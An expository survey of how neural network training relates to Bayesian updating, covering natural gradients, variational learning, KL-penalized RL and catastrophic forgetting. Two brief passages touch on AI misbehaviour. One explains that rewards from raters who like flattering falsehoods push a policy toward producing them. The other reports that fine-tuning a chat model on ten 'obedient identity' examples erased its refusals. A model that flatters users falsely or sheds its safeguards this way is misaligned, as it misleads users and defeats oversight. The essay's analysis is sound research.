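The approximation is poor for steep directions. The two weights from the last section have curvatures 1 and 0.01. After 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.04 on 1000 examples, the matching prior has a standard deviation of 14 in the steep direction and 0.11 in the flat one. A Bayesian who used 0.11 for both would retain about 7% of the initial distance in the steep direction, while gradient descent retains practically none. Every stopping time matches some Gaussian prior, but the prior's shape depends on the curvature, and hence on the inputs in the new dataset. Someone who chose a prior before seeing the data would not normally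 choose this one. The match also covers only the posterior mean, since a single run gives no information about the posterior's width.

### Natural gradients and the Kalman filter

For the coin, the gradient of the log loss is (p − x)/[p(1 − p)], so ordinary SGD with a shrinking learning rate does not reproduce the posterior predictive, (h + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying the gradient by p(1 − p) and using a learning rate of 1/(n + 2) at the nth toss reproduces it exactly. The factor p(1 − p) is the inverse of the Fisher information, which is the average curvature of the log loss when the model's predictions are correct, so the rescaled gradient is a natural gradient.

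*Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) proves a much more general equivalence, between natural gradient descent and the extended Kalman filter. A Kalman filter estimates a hidden state, such as the position of a spacecraft, from noisy measurements. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the state and updates the mean and covariance after every measurement. The extended version handles nonlinear models by using a linear approximation around the current estimate. Ollivier treats a network's weights as a hidden state that never changes, and each training example as a noisy measurement of that state. The filter is then identical at every step to natural gradient descent with learning rate 1/(t + 1) at step t, if the natural gradient uses a running average of the Fisher matrix. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, both therefore compute the exact posterior.

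The equivalence gives familiar training settings a Bayesian meaning:

| Natural gradient setting | Meaning in the Kalman filter |
|---|---|
| Initial Fisher matrix | Inverse covariance of the prior |
| Learning rate 1/(t + t_0) | The prior weighs as much as t_0 observations |
| Constant learning rate η | Old observations lose a fraction η of their weight at every step |
| Learning rate proportional to 1/√t | Roughly the last √t observations count |

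A constant learning rate also erases the prior exponentially fast. Ollivier restores it by adding a pull towards the prior mean at each step and a matching term in the Fisher matrix. A follow-up paper, *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (Ollivier, 2019), extended the result from fixed weights to hidden states that change over time.

In a nonlinear network the algebra still holds, but the filter no longer gives the exact posterior. Suppose a network outputs w², its prior for w is a Gaussian centred on 0, and the measured outputs are close to 1. The posterior has two peaks, near 1 and −1. At w = 0 the slope of w² is zero, so the filter treats every measurement as uninformative about w, and its estimate stays at 0. If the estimate starts at 0.1, it moves toward the peak at 1, and the filter never represents the peak at −1. The order of the examples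 can also affect the result, even with the 1/(t + 1) rate, because earlier examples determine where the filter makes its straight-line approximation for later ones.

The other obstacle is that the covariance matrix, like the full preconditioner for SGD, is too big to store for a large network. Ollivier leaves open how much his recommendations depend on having the full matrix. *Bayesian Natural Gradient Fine-Tuning of CLIP Models via Kalman Filtering* (Abdi, Sun and Pan, 2025) keeps the problem small by fine-tuning only an adapter attached to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The paper reports accuracy better than or comparable to other methods on familiar data, and more robust results on unfamiliar data. However, the update is only loosely Bayesian, because the filter treats the similarity between an image and its correct caption as a noisy measurement whose value is always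 1. The filter also shrinks the change in the mean when an example is surprising, without making the same correction to the covariance.

### Training a whole distribution

Variational training avoids having to find a posterior hidden in an ordinary optimiser. Its objective is to choose a distribution q over the weights that minimises

F(q) = E_q[N L(θ)] + D(q ‖ p)

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q, L is the average log loss on N examples, and p is the prior. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Write Z for the integral of p(θ) exp(−N L(θ)) over all weights, so that the posterior is p(θ) exp(−N L(θ)) / Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

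F(q) = D(q ‖ posterior) − log Z

Since log Z does not depend on q, the best q is the exact posterior. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) credits this formulation to the statistician Arnold Zellner. If the loss is not a log loss, the minimiser is a "generalized posterior", which has the same form but does not come from a likelihood.

The proof lets q be any distribution, but in practice q belongs to a restricted family, usually Gaussians with independent weights. Suppose the true posterior for two weights is Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best independent Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A wider q would put more probability on combinations with one weight high and the other low, which are improbable under the posterior, and D(q ‖ posterior) penalises this heavily.

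The effect on a prediction depends on how the output combines the two weights. If the output is their sum, the posterior variance is 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.38, a tenth of the correct value. If the output is their difference, the posterior variance is 0.2, and the approximation again gives 0.38, nearly twice the correct value. So variational training with independent weights can make a model overconfident about one question and underconfident about another after the same evidence. Farquhar's theorem shows that good solutions with independent weights exist, but the approximation around the solution that training finds still has this error.

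### The Bayesian learning rule

Khan and Rue apply natural gradient descent to the variational objective, adjusting the parameters of the distribution q instead of a single set of weights. They call this update the Bayesian learning rule, and derive many algorithms from it by varying the family of q and the approximations to the gradient.

When the prior and likelihood belong to matching families, like the Gaussians in the measurement example, one step with a learning rate of 1 gives the exact posterior. Ordinary gradient descent comes from much cruder choices: fixing the covariance of a Gaussian q so that only its mean can move, and replacing the average loss over q with the loss at that mean. Computing the gradient on a mini-batch then gives SGD. If the covariance can also change, the same steps lead to Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. Adam requires a separate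 variance for each weight and several further approximations, including a square root that does not follow from the derivation.

This is a real unification, but it only weakly supports calling ordinary training Bayesian. The derivation of SGD fixes the width of q in advance, so the data cannot change it. It also replaces the average loss under q with the loss at the mean, which removes the last effect of that width. Khan and Rue do not claim that successful algorithms work well because the rule can derive them. The derivations are more useful for identifying what an optimiser would have to restore to represent uncertainty.

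### Variational training on large networks

Until recently, variational training was too unstable or took too much computation for large networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) that takes about as much computation as Adam. IVON keeps a mean and a variance for every weight. At each step it samples weights from this distribution and computes the gradient there. It then multiplies the gradient by the sample's displacement from the mean and divides by the variance to get a noisy estimate of the curvature. Finally, it updates the mean with a Newton-like step and gives a smaller variance to weights with a larger running curvature estimate.

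Shen and colleagues trained three language models of the GPT-2 design from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. Compared with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, IVON lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) on held-out text from 18.1 to 17.9 for the smallest model and from 13.0 to 12.6 for the largest, which had 773 million weights. On the ImageNet photo dataset, IVON reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for AdamW, and reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.066 to 0.022. SGD did better than AdamW on ImageNet, with 76.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.038, but not as well as IVON.

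The fine-tuning results are more modest. On eight language-understanding tasks, IVON improved the average score of DeBERTaV3, a model with 440 million weights, from 90.7 to 91.1. Previously published AdamW scores for the same model average 91.4, although Shen and colleagues could not reproduce them. These tests used only the mean of IVON's distribution, so they show that it is a good optimiser but do not test whether its variances are right.

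Better evidence about the posterior comes from a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised chips. An earlier version of IVON won both tracks, but the winning entry combined five independently trained Gaussians. On CIFAR-10 images, one IVON Gaussian had a log loss of 0.219, an ensemble of five ordinary SGD networks had 0.198, and five combined IVON Gaussians had 0.179. Separate training runs evidently capture something that a single Gaussian does not.

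Work on language models in 2026 has pushed the method further while narrowing what it treats as uncertain:

- *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) fits a distribution only over a last layer and ordinary point values for the adapter weights below it. On two LLaMA models with 7 and 8 billion weights, it reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods across six benchmarks.
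- *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) applies IVON to fine-tuning for questions about sound recordings, and cites earlier work in which IVON improved the calibration of language models fine-tuned through small added matrices.
- Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, use IVON in reinforcement learning, where a 7-billion-weight model learns from automatic checks of its own answers. Drawing several sets of weights per problem makes the attempted answers more varied. Their best version raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0 to 44.0 for one model and from 45.4 to 46.9 for another.

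The gains in the last study are small, and the reported standard errors (about half a point or less) measure variation across repeated answers, not repeated training runs. More relevant here, the main experiments discard the variances that IVON learned during the preceding stage of fine-tuning and start again from a constant, so that the method can work on any downloaded model. A Bayesian would use the whole posterior from one stage as the prior for the next, but this procedure keeps only the posterior's mean.

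IVON's reliability is also in dispute. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds when training a network with only 83 weights on 200 examples, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. The paper proposes a rival method, so the test is not neutral, and on one seed where IVON did work, IVON had a much better log loss outside the range of the training data than the new method (−0.40 against 0.54). Still, IVON can train a 773-million-weight model and fail on an 83-weight one, so it clearly depends a good deal on its settings.

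### Cold posteriors

One of those settings changes what IVON is trying to compute. In place of N, the number of examples, its objective has an adjustable factor λ:

λ E_q[L(θ)] + D(q ‖ p)

By the same derivation as before, the best unrestricted q is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power λ/N. Setting λ = N gives the ordinary posterior. A larger λ counts every example more than once and gives a tempered or "cold" posterior, with temperature N/λ. For seven heads in ten tosses, setting λ = 10N gives the posterior for 70 heads in 100. The predicted probability of heads rises only from 0.667 to 0.696, but the standard deviation of the bias falls from 0.13 to 0.045.

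Researchers have repeatedly found that Bayesian neural networks predict better with a "cold" posterior, one with a temperature below 1, whereas conditionalization requires a temperature of exactly 1. Shen and colleagues list this problem among the suspected reasons why variational training had lagged. Izmailov and colleagues, who approximated the posterior far more accurately, found little sign of the effect and attributed it largely to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. A low temperature in effect counts each example more than once, which can be justified. If several annotators checked every label and discarded the doubtful ones, a surviving label is stronger evidence than a likelihood designed for noisy labels assumes. The cold posterior then approximates conditionalization on a better model of the data. A low temperature that only compensates for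 a bad prior or an overly wide approximation has no such justification, and better predictions alone don't show which case applies.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues describe λ = 10^9 as common, while their reinforcement-learning dataset has about 17,000 problems. They use λ to control how much the sampled models differ. Used this way, λ no longer measures the amount of evidence, and the width of q shouldn't be read as a degree of belief.

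When training happens in stages, tempering can also make the result depend on the order of the data. Raising only the likelihood to a power preserves order invariance, because powers of likelihoods still multiply in any order. Some versions raise the prior to the same power, which breaks order invariance. At a temperature of one half, such an update squares the product of the prior and the likelihood, so applying it to one dataset and then another counts the first dataset four times and the second twice. The oldest evidence then has too much influence, which is the opposite of the bias from a constant learning rate.

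### Reward as evidence

Many language models go through reinforcement learning after their initial training. The model generates answers, a reward function r scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model's distribution over answers is called its policy. If the objective is expected reward alone, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. To prevent this collapse, engineers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the old policy π_0:

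J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β D(π ‖ π_0)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is variational inference in another notation. The derivation is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version that keeps β explicit. Define

π*(x) = π_0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then r(x) = β log[π*(x)/π_0(x)] + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

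J(π) = −β D(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

The objective is highest when π = π*, which is the old policy π_0 reweighted by exp(r/β) and rescaled. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with π_0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. The probabilities are over answers, not weights, so this is a claim about a single model, even though fine-tuning changes the model.

Suppose the old policy gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and B's reward is higher by 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). With β = 1, the likelihood ratio in favour of B is 3, so the odds of B rise from 1:4 to 3:4 and its probability rises to 0.43. Halving β to 0.5 squares the ratio to 9 and raises B's probability to 0.69. Halving it again gives a ratio of 81 and a probability of 0.95. Each halving is equivalent to receiving all the evidence a second time, so β is another temperature.

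Filtering the old policy's answers gives the same posterior without training. If the rewards are −1.10 for A and 0 for B, and β = 1, the filter keeps every B and keeps each A with probability exp(−1.10) ≈ 1/3. B then makes up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/3) ≈ 0.43 of the kept answers, as before. Korbak and colleagues treat such filtering as a sampling-based counterpart of reinforcement learning, with the same target.

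### When is exp(reward/β) a likelihood?

Any positive function can reweight a prior, but exp(r/β) is a likelihood only if it is the probability of some evidence given the answer, so it cannot exceed 1. Korbak and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never positive. This restriction is mild because subtracting a constant from all rewards leaves π* unchanged, so any reward with an upper limit can be shifted to meet it.

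The harder condition is that an event with the right probabilities must exist. Korbak and colleagues give an example in which r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive. If β = 1, π* is exactly the old policy's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. In the limiting case where each text is definitely inoffensive or definitely offensive, the update gives offensive texts probability 0 and rescales the rest, as conditionalization requires. Setting β = 1/2 conditions on two independent judges both finding the text inoffensive, but if there is only one judge, it counts the same verdict twice.

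Rewards from human preferences fit the Bayesian interpretation less well. Engineers usually train the reward model so that a reward difference d means a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. In the two-answer example, people would prefer B to A 75% of the time. If the evidence is that a person prefers the answer to a reference answer exactly as good as A, its probability is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, whereas exp(r) gives 3. Training the reward model does not select a β that would make the two agree for all answers.

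The subject of the evidence also matters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the result as an update of the pre-trained model in which the reward specifies the log likelihood. The hypotheses in this update are possible texts. If raters like flattering falsehoods, π* correctly gives the texts that the pre-trained model would produce conditional on high ratings, and these will contain more flattering falsehoods. Because the update contains no evidence that the falsehoods are true, a policy can be an accurate posterior over texts and still be very unreliable about the world.

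### Does training reach the optimum?

The derivation identifies the best policy, π*, but does not show that a training run finds it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a target that does not capture what people want and failing to approximate the chosen target. They note that the network may not be able to represent π*.

Training can fail to reach a target that the model can represent, because the model learns only from answers it generates. Suppose the old policy gives a correct answer with probability one in a million, and the reward implies a likelihood ratio of a billion in its favour. The posterior probability of that answer is 0.999. But if the model generates answers in groups of 16, as in the experiments by Venkatkrishna and colleagues, only about one group in 62,500 will contain the correct answer. Until one does, all the answers are wrong and get the same reward,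 so the method they build on provides no training signal.

That method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), also departs from the Bayesian objective. Venkatkrishna and colleagues follow earlier work in leaving out the KL penalty, and without it π* is no longer the optimum. GRPO also subtracts the average reward of each group of answers and divides by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, their normalised scores differ by 2 when half the answers are correct, and by about 4.1 when one in sixteen is. With a KL penalty of β = 1, using these scores as rewards would give likelihood ratios of about 7 and 62. The normalised scores cannot be log likelihoods, because a likelihood does not depend on how probable the hypothesis already was.

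*Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that using an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. The early-stopped policy has the same KL divergence from the old policy as some member of the family π*, but it can distribute the change over answers quite differently.

Korbak and colleagues also mention an experimental pattern that their account does not yet explain: average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the old policy. For small changes, exact posteriors with gradually falling β follow this law. If V is the variance of the reward under the old policy, the average reward rises by about V/β and the divergence is about V/(2β²), so the gain is about √(2V) times the square root of the divergence. But almost any smooth path away from the old policy that raises reward also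 follows such a law at first, because reward grows in proportion to the change and divergence in proportion to its square. A better test would use a problem with few enough answers to compute all of π*, and compare the trained policy's probability for each answer with the exact value.

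## Why does fine-tuning make models forget, and would a Bayesian forget?

A network trained only on new data often loses much of what it learned earlier, even when the new data doesn't contradict it. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. A Bayesian would not forget in this way, because the prior she updates on the new data already includes what she learned from the old data.

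### Yesterday's posterior is today's prior

A Bayesian can update on one batch of data at a time, as she did with the coin tosses. If batches A and B are independent given the parameter θ, then

p(θ | A, B) ∝ p(B | θ) p(θ | A)

The last factor is the posterior from batch A, which serves as the prior for B. Once she has that posterior, she no longer needs the data in A.

For Gaussians, the posterior mean is an average of the two estimates, weighted by precision (one divided by the variance). Suppose the old data put θ at 0 with precision 9, and the new data put it at 1 with precision 1. The posterior has precision 10 and mean

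(9 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.1

Fine-tuning starts at θ = 0 and minimises the loss on the new data, (θ − 1)²/2. If it runs to convergence, it ends at θ = 1. This would be true even if the old data had a precision of 9,000, because the starting weight contains the old estimate but no information about how much evidence supported it.

The Bayesian also loses some accuracy on the old data. Moving from 0 to 0.1 raises her loss on that data by 9 × 0.1²/2 = 0.045, compared with 4.5 for the fine-tuned model. A drop in performance on an old task is therefore a departure from conditionalization only if it is larger than the drop for a Bayesian who has both batches.

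### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this recursion into a training method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log p(θ | A, B) = L_B(θ) − log p(θ | A) + constant

where L_B is the total log loss on B. Training on A has already found weights θ_A that minimise −log p(θ | A). The gradient of that term is zero at θ_A, so the simplest approximation nearby is a quadratic bowl centred there. The bowl's curvature is roughly the number of old examples times the Fisher information. The full matrix is again too large to store, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number F_i per weight, and minimises

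L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

This acts like a spring between each weight and its old value, stiffer for weights that strongly affect the predictions on A. In the one-parameter example, λF is 9, and (θ − 1)²/2 + 9θ²/2 is minimized at exactly θ = 0.1. Strictly, λ should be the number of old examples, but engineers usually tune it.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain SGD, errors on the first task rose steeply once training on the second began. Penalizing changes to all the weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network did well on both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Without EWC, the total over all ten games stayed below 1,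 while agents with EWC learned several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiment and also found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

Keeping only the diagonal is one way this problem can arise. Suppose the output on task A depends only on the sum of two weights, which A's data place at 0 with precision 9, while task B's data place the first weight at 1 with precision 1. Weights of 1 and −1 fit both tasks perfectly, and exact updating finds them. After learning A, EWC pulls each weight separately toward 0 with precision 9, so training on B ends at 0.1 and 0, which fits B poorly and is slightly wrong on A. If B comes first, EWC does find 1 and −1, so the effect of task order comes entirely from the approximation.

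A further error appears with a third task, C. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested that training on C could use two penalties, one centred on the weights after A and the other on the weights after B. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, pointed out that this counts A twice, because training on B already included the penalty for A. Suppose three tasks each estimate the same parameter with precision 1. The Bayesian answer is the plain average of the three estimates, but separate penalties give A a weight of 1/2, B 1/6 and C 1/3. Huszár's correction keeps a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, and adds up the Fisher information from all the earlier tasks. He also notes that tuning λ separately for each task can hide the bias.

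### Passing on a whole distribution

Variational continual learning (VCL), which Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Variational Continual Learning*, applies variational training to each batch in turn. After batch A has produced an approximate posterior q_A, training on B minimises

E_q[L_B(θ)] + D(q ‖ q_A)

This is the earlier variational objective, with q_A in place of the original prior. If the permitted family contains the exact posterior at every step, the method is exact. Otherwise the error at each step becomes part of the next prior and can accumulate. Nguyen and colleagues use Gaussians with independent weights, which have the same problem as EWC in the two-weight example. To partly protect against these errors, they also tried storing a small sample of old examples, called a coreset, for the network to revisit.

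They compared average accuracy on ten scrambled-digit tasks and on five tasks that each required telling two digits apart:

| Method | Scrambled digits | Digit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| VCL | 90% | 97.0% |
| VCL with a coreset | 93% | about 98.4% |
| EWC | 84% | 63.1% |
| Diagonal Laplace propagation | 82% | 61.2% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86% | 98.9% |

Diagonal Laplace propagation is essentially Huszár's single-penalty version. It did slightly worse than EWC on both problems, even though its derivation is more faithful. Synaptic intelligence, which protects weights using a measure of importance that does not come from a posterior, beat plain VCL on the digit pairs.

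The high scores on digit pairs also depended on a separate output layer for each pair. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) found in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* that VCL with a single shared output layer barely improved on SGD. In their harder version, where the network had to choose among all ten digits, VCL scored 33%, while a network that knew only the last two digits would have scored 20%. Farquhar, who tested both VCL and EWC, concluded that neither approximation captures enough of the posterior for sequential updating.

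Kessler and colleagues then tested whether a better posterior would prevent forgetting. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method available, to train a network with only ten hidden units on five tasks in turn. Each task was to separate circles from squares in a plane. After each one, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the sampled weights and used it as the prior for the next. The network still forgot, and it did worse than VCL with separate output layers.

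The same network reached 100% accuracy when Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was run on all five tasks at once, so the network was not too small. Kessler and colleagues trace the failure to the fitted mixture. Weights drawn from the mixture did as well on the current task as the original samples, but the mixture assigned too little probability to some regions that later tasks needed. A small error of this kind can greatly distort the next update. Suppose the true posterior gives such a region a probability of 0.001 and the fitted density gives it 10^−12. If the next task's data favour that region by a factor of a million, its probability should rise to 0.999, but with the fitted prior it rises only to about one in a million.

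Kessler and colleagues describe the samples as coming from the true posterior, but they fitted a density to those samples and passed that on to the next task. The experiment is therefore evidence that a posterior over the weights of even a tiny network is very hard to summarise well enough to reuse, not that conditionalization causes forgetting.

### When exact updating loses accuracy

Kessler and colleagues also give an example in which the updating is exact. A learner assumes that all her measurements have the same unknown mean. The first 110 come from a source with mean −1 and the next 110 from a source with mean 1. Her estimate ends close to 0, which is wrong for both sources. With 20 measurements from the first source and 200 from the second, it ends near (−20 + 200)/220 ≈ 0.82, which is much farther from the first source's mean than from the second's.

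Here the model is misspecified, since no single mean describes both sources. Better updating would not help her. To do well on both sources, she needs hypotheses that allow for two. The network in the circles-and-squares experiment already had adequate hypotheses but lost probability when the mixture replaced the posterior. Both failures appear as a drop in old-task accuracy, but they require different repairs.

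Kessler and colleagues recommend modelling how the tasks arise instead of passing on a distribution over all the weights. Their method keeps a probability distribution only over the typical representation of each class. It scored 94% on the ten-digit problem, compared with 53% for VCL with a coreset, but it also stored 200 examples from each task.

### Forgetting as inconsistency

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, propose a definition of forgetting that does not use accuracy at all. It concerns whether a learner's predictions about future data would survive training on data that only repeat those predictions:

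1. Record the probability that the learner gives to every possible sequence of future observations.
2. Generate k observations from the learner's own predictions and train it on them.
3. Average the updated predictions over many such simulations and compare them with the original ones.

Simulated data contain no information beyond the learner's existing predictions, so updating on them should not change those predictions on average. The learner's "propensity to forget" is the divergence between its original predictions and its average predictions after the update.

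The uniform-prior Bayesian who has seen seven heads in ten tosses gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.46. After one more simulated toss, this becomes 0.49 if it lands heads, which has probability 2/3, and 0.40 if it lands tails. The probability-weighted average is still 0.46. Sanati and colleagues prove that any exact Bayesian has zero propensity to forget, even with a misspecified model. The learner who ended up between −1 and 1 therefore doesn't forget in their sense, though she does in Kessler and colleagues' sense, because her accuracy on the first source fell.

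A learner might predict heads with probability 0.6 on every future toss and, after each toss, move that prediction a tenth of the way towards the outcome. One simulated toss moves the prediction to 0.64 or 0.54, and the average remains 0.6. But the probability of two heads in a row is 0.36 before the simulated toss and averages 0.3624 after it. The learner fails the condition only slightly, even though tosses from long ago have almost no effect on its prediction. A learner that never updates meets the condition exactly. The measure detects inconsistent updating, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the learner has kept much from its old data.

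Sanati and colleagues trained small networks on regression, classification and image-like generation tasks, simulating up to 40 updates ahead. The propensity to forget was above zero in every case, even when all the training data came from one unchanging source, and it jumped when the task changed. When they varied the momentum (how far earlier steps carry over into later ones) and the number of weights, the networks that learned fastest had an intermediate propensity to forget. This suggests that suppressing all forgetting may also suppress useful learning in a learner that can only approximate the posterior. But the result concerns training speed on small problems, and does not show that the lost information was worthless.

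### How much do language models forget?

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, measured forgetting with invented biographies so that they knew exactly which facts a model had seen. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

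Most of the facts were still in the weights. Zheng and colleagues checked this by briefly retraining the model on questions about half of the original people and then testing it on the other half. The retraining could not have supplied the missing facts, since none of its questions were about the people in the test. Recovered accuracy was nearly 100% after the first 150 steps of training on the new people and still 96% at the end of that training. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model still has the knowledge but has lost the ability to apply it to the task.

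Refusals in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an openly available chat model, showed a similar pattern. Training on ten examples that gave the model a new, fully obedient identity reduced its score for resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. In the biography experiment, freezing the lowest layers of the network during training raised old-task accuracy from 11% to 44%, while the best other method that stored no old data reached 22%.

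Lost facts sometimes return without retraining on old data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of biographies, A and B, and then only on new people whose answers overlapped with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of A and B fell slowly and steadily.

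Their explanation starts from how a network represents the subject of each fact. They write the representation of subject i as

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

where μ is a component common to all subjects and e_i is specific to one. Two different subjects then overlap by about α, so a weight change that corrects the answer for one also pushes the internal states for all the others, in proportion to α. If the new answers all lie in one part of the vocabulary, these pushes have a common direction and add up. The shared push has strength α, while each new fact's own correction has strength 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and 1000 new facts, the shared push is 500 times stronger. It moves all the old facts together towards the new answers, leaving the differences between them mostly intact.

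The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. A large shared shift leaves less of that length for the part specific to each fact. At first this improves the model's answers about the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it, and the model can recall the old facts again too. Small fact-specific changes accumulate and cause the later decline. In a small Transformer (the standard architecture of language models), subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

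Both studies show that measuring only accuracy exaggerates how much information fine-tuning destroys. But conditionalization is a rule about probabilities, so a model violates it when a correct answer falls from near certainty to a low probability without any evidence against it, even if the information remains in the weights. A Bayesian might well learn from the new biographies that the next stranger's answer will probably come from the same part of the vocabulary. The shared shift applies that expectation even to people whose answers the model already knows, which a Bayesian would not do.

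### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The amount of forgetting also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce answers from elsewhere, with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks but caused substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

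The best predictor of forgetting was D(π_0 ‖ π), the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence low, which connects it with conditionalization. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Of all policies that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest D(π ‖ π_0) is the old policy conditional on the answer being correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the correct policy closest to the old one, even without a KL penalty, under assumptions that include a convex set of available policies.

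In their image task, the network classifies digits as odd or even by naming a digit, and any digit with the right parity counts as correct. Suppose it sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.70, "0" a probability of 0.02, the other even digits 0.08 and the odd digits 0.20. Conditioning on "even" removes the odd digits and raises "4" to 0.875, with a divergence from the original distribution of −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Supervised training that labels every even digit "0" is just as correct, but its divergence is −log 0.02 ≈ 3.9.

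When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels to minimise the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So forgetting depends on the distribution the model is trained towards. They also tested whether learning from wrong answers explained why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary supervised training. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training.

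This account has two gaps. The theorem is about minimising D(π ‖ π_0), but the best predictor of forgetting was the reverse divergence, D(π_0 ‖ π), although both predicted well in the image experiment, explaining 93% and 96% of the variation. The divergence is also measured only on the new task, so it cannot by itself explain why answers to unrelated questions change. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still lack a mechanism.

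### When old data deserve less weight

A changing world can justify some forgetting, as with the drifting quantity that suited a constant learning rate. How much it justifies depends on how the world changes. The simplest model of change is a random walk, in which the parameter moves between batches by a random Gaussian amount with variance Q:

θ_new = θ_old + drift

If the old posterior had variance P, the prior for the new batch has variance P + Q. In the opening example, P is 1/9. If Q is 8/9, the precision of the old estimate falls from 9 to 1, and the posterior mean after the new batch is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Q would have to be about 99 for the mean to reach 0.99, which is close to where fine-tuning converges. With Q that large, the parameter would typically have moved by about 10 between the batches, although the old data located it to within about a third.

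Kessler and colleagues use a related model for network weights, in which each weight also shrinks towards zero by a fraction ϑ at every step:

θ_new = (1 − ϑ) θ_old + drift

This suits a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed level, since without new evidence the estimate returns to that level.

A simpler practice is to multiply the old precision by a constant γ below 1 whenever new data arrive. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes a version of EWC that does this to the Fisher information from earlier tasks. For a single parameter under the random walk, this is exact if Q = (1/γ − 1)P. That assumption is odd while P is still shrinking, because the world would have to change more slowly as the learner knew more. If γ is 0.9 and every batch has precision 1, the posterior precision eventually settles at 10 and the required Q at about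 0.011, the same steady drift that justifies a constant learning rate of 0.1.

The model must also reflect which facts can change. A person's employer may change but their date of birth cannot, so a Bayesian would discount old evidence about the employer but not about the date of birth. Fine-tuning does not have this distinction built in. Each extra pass through the new data also overwrites more of the old estimate, even though the facts have had no more time to change.

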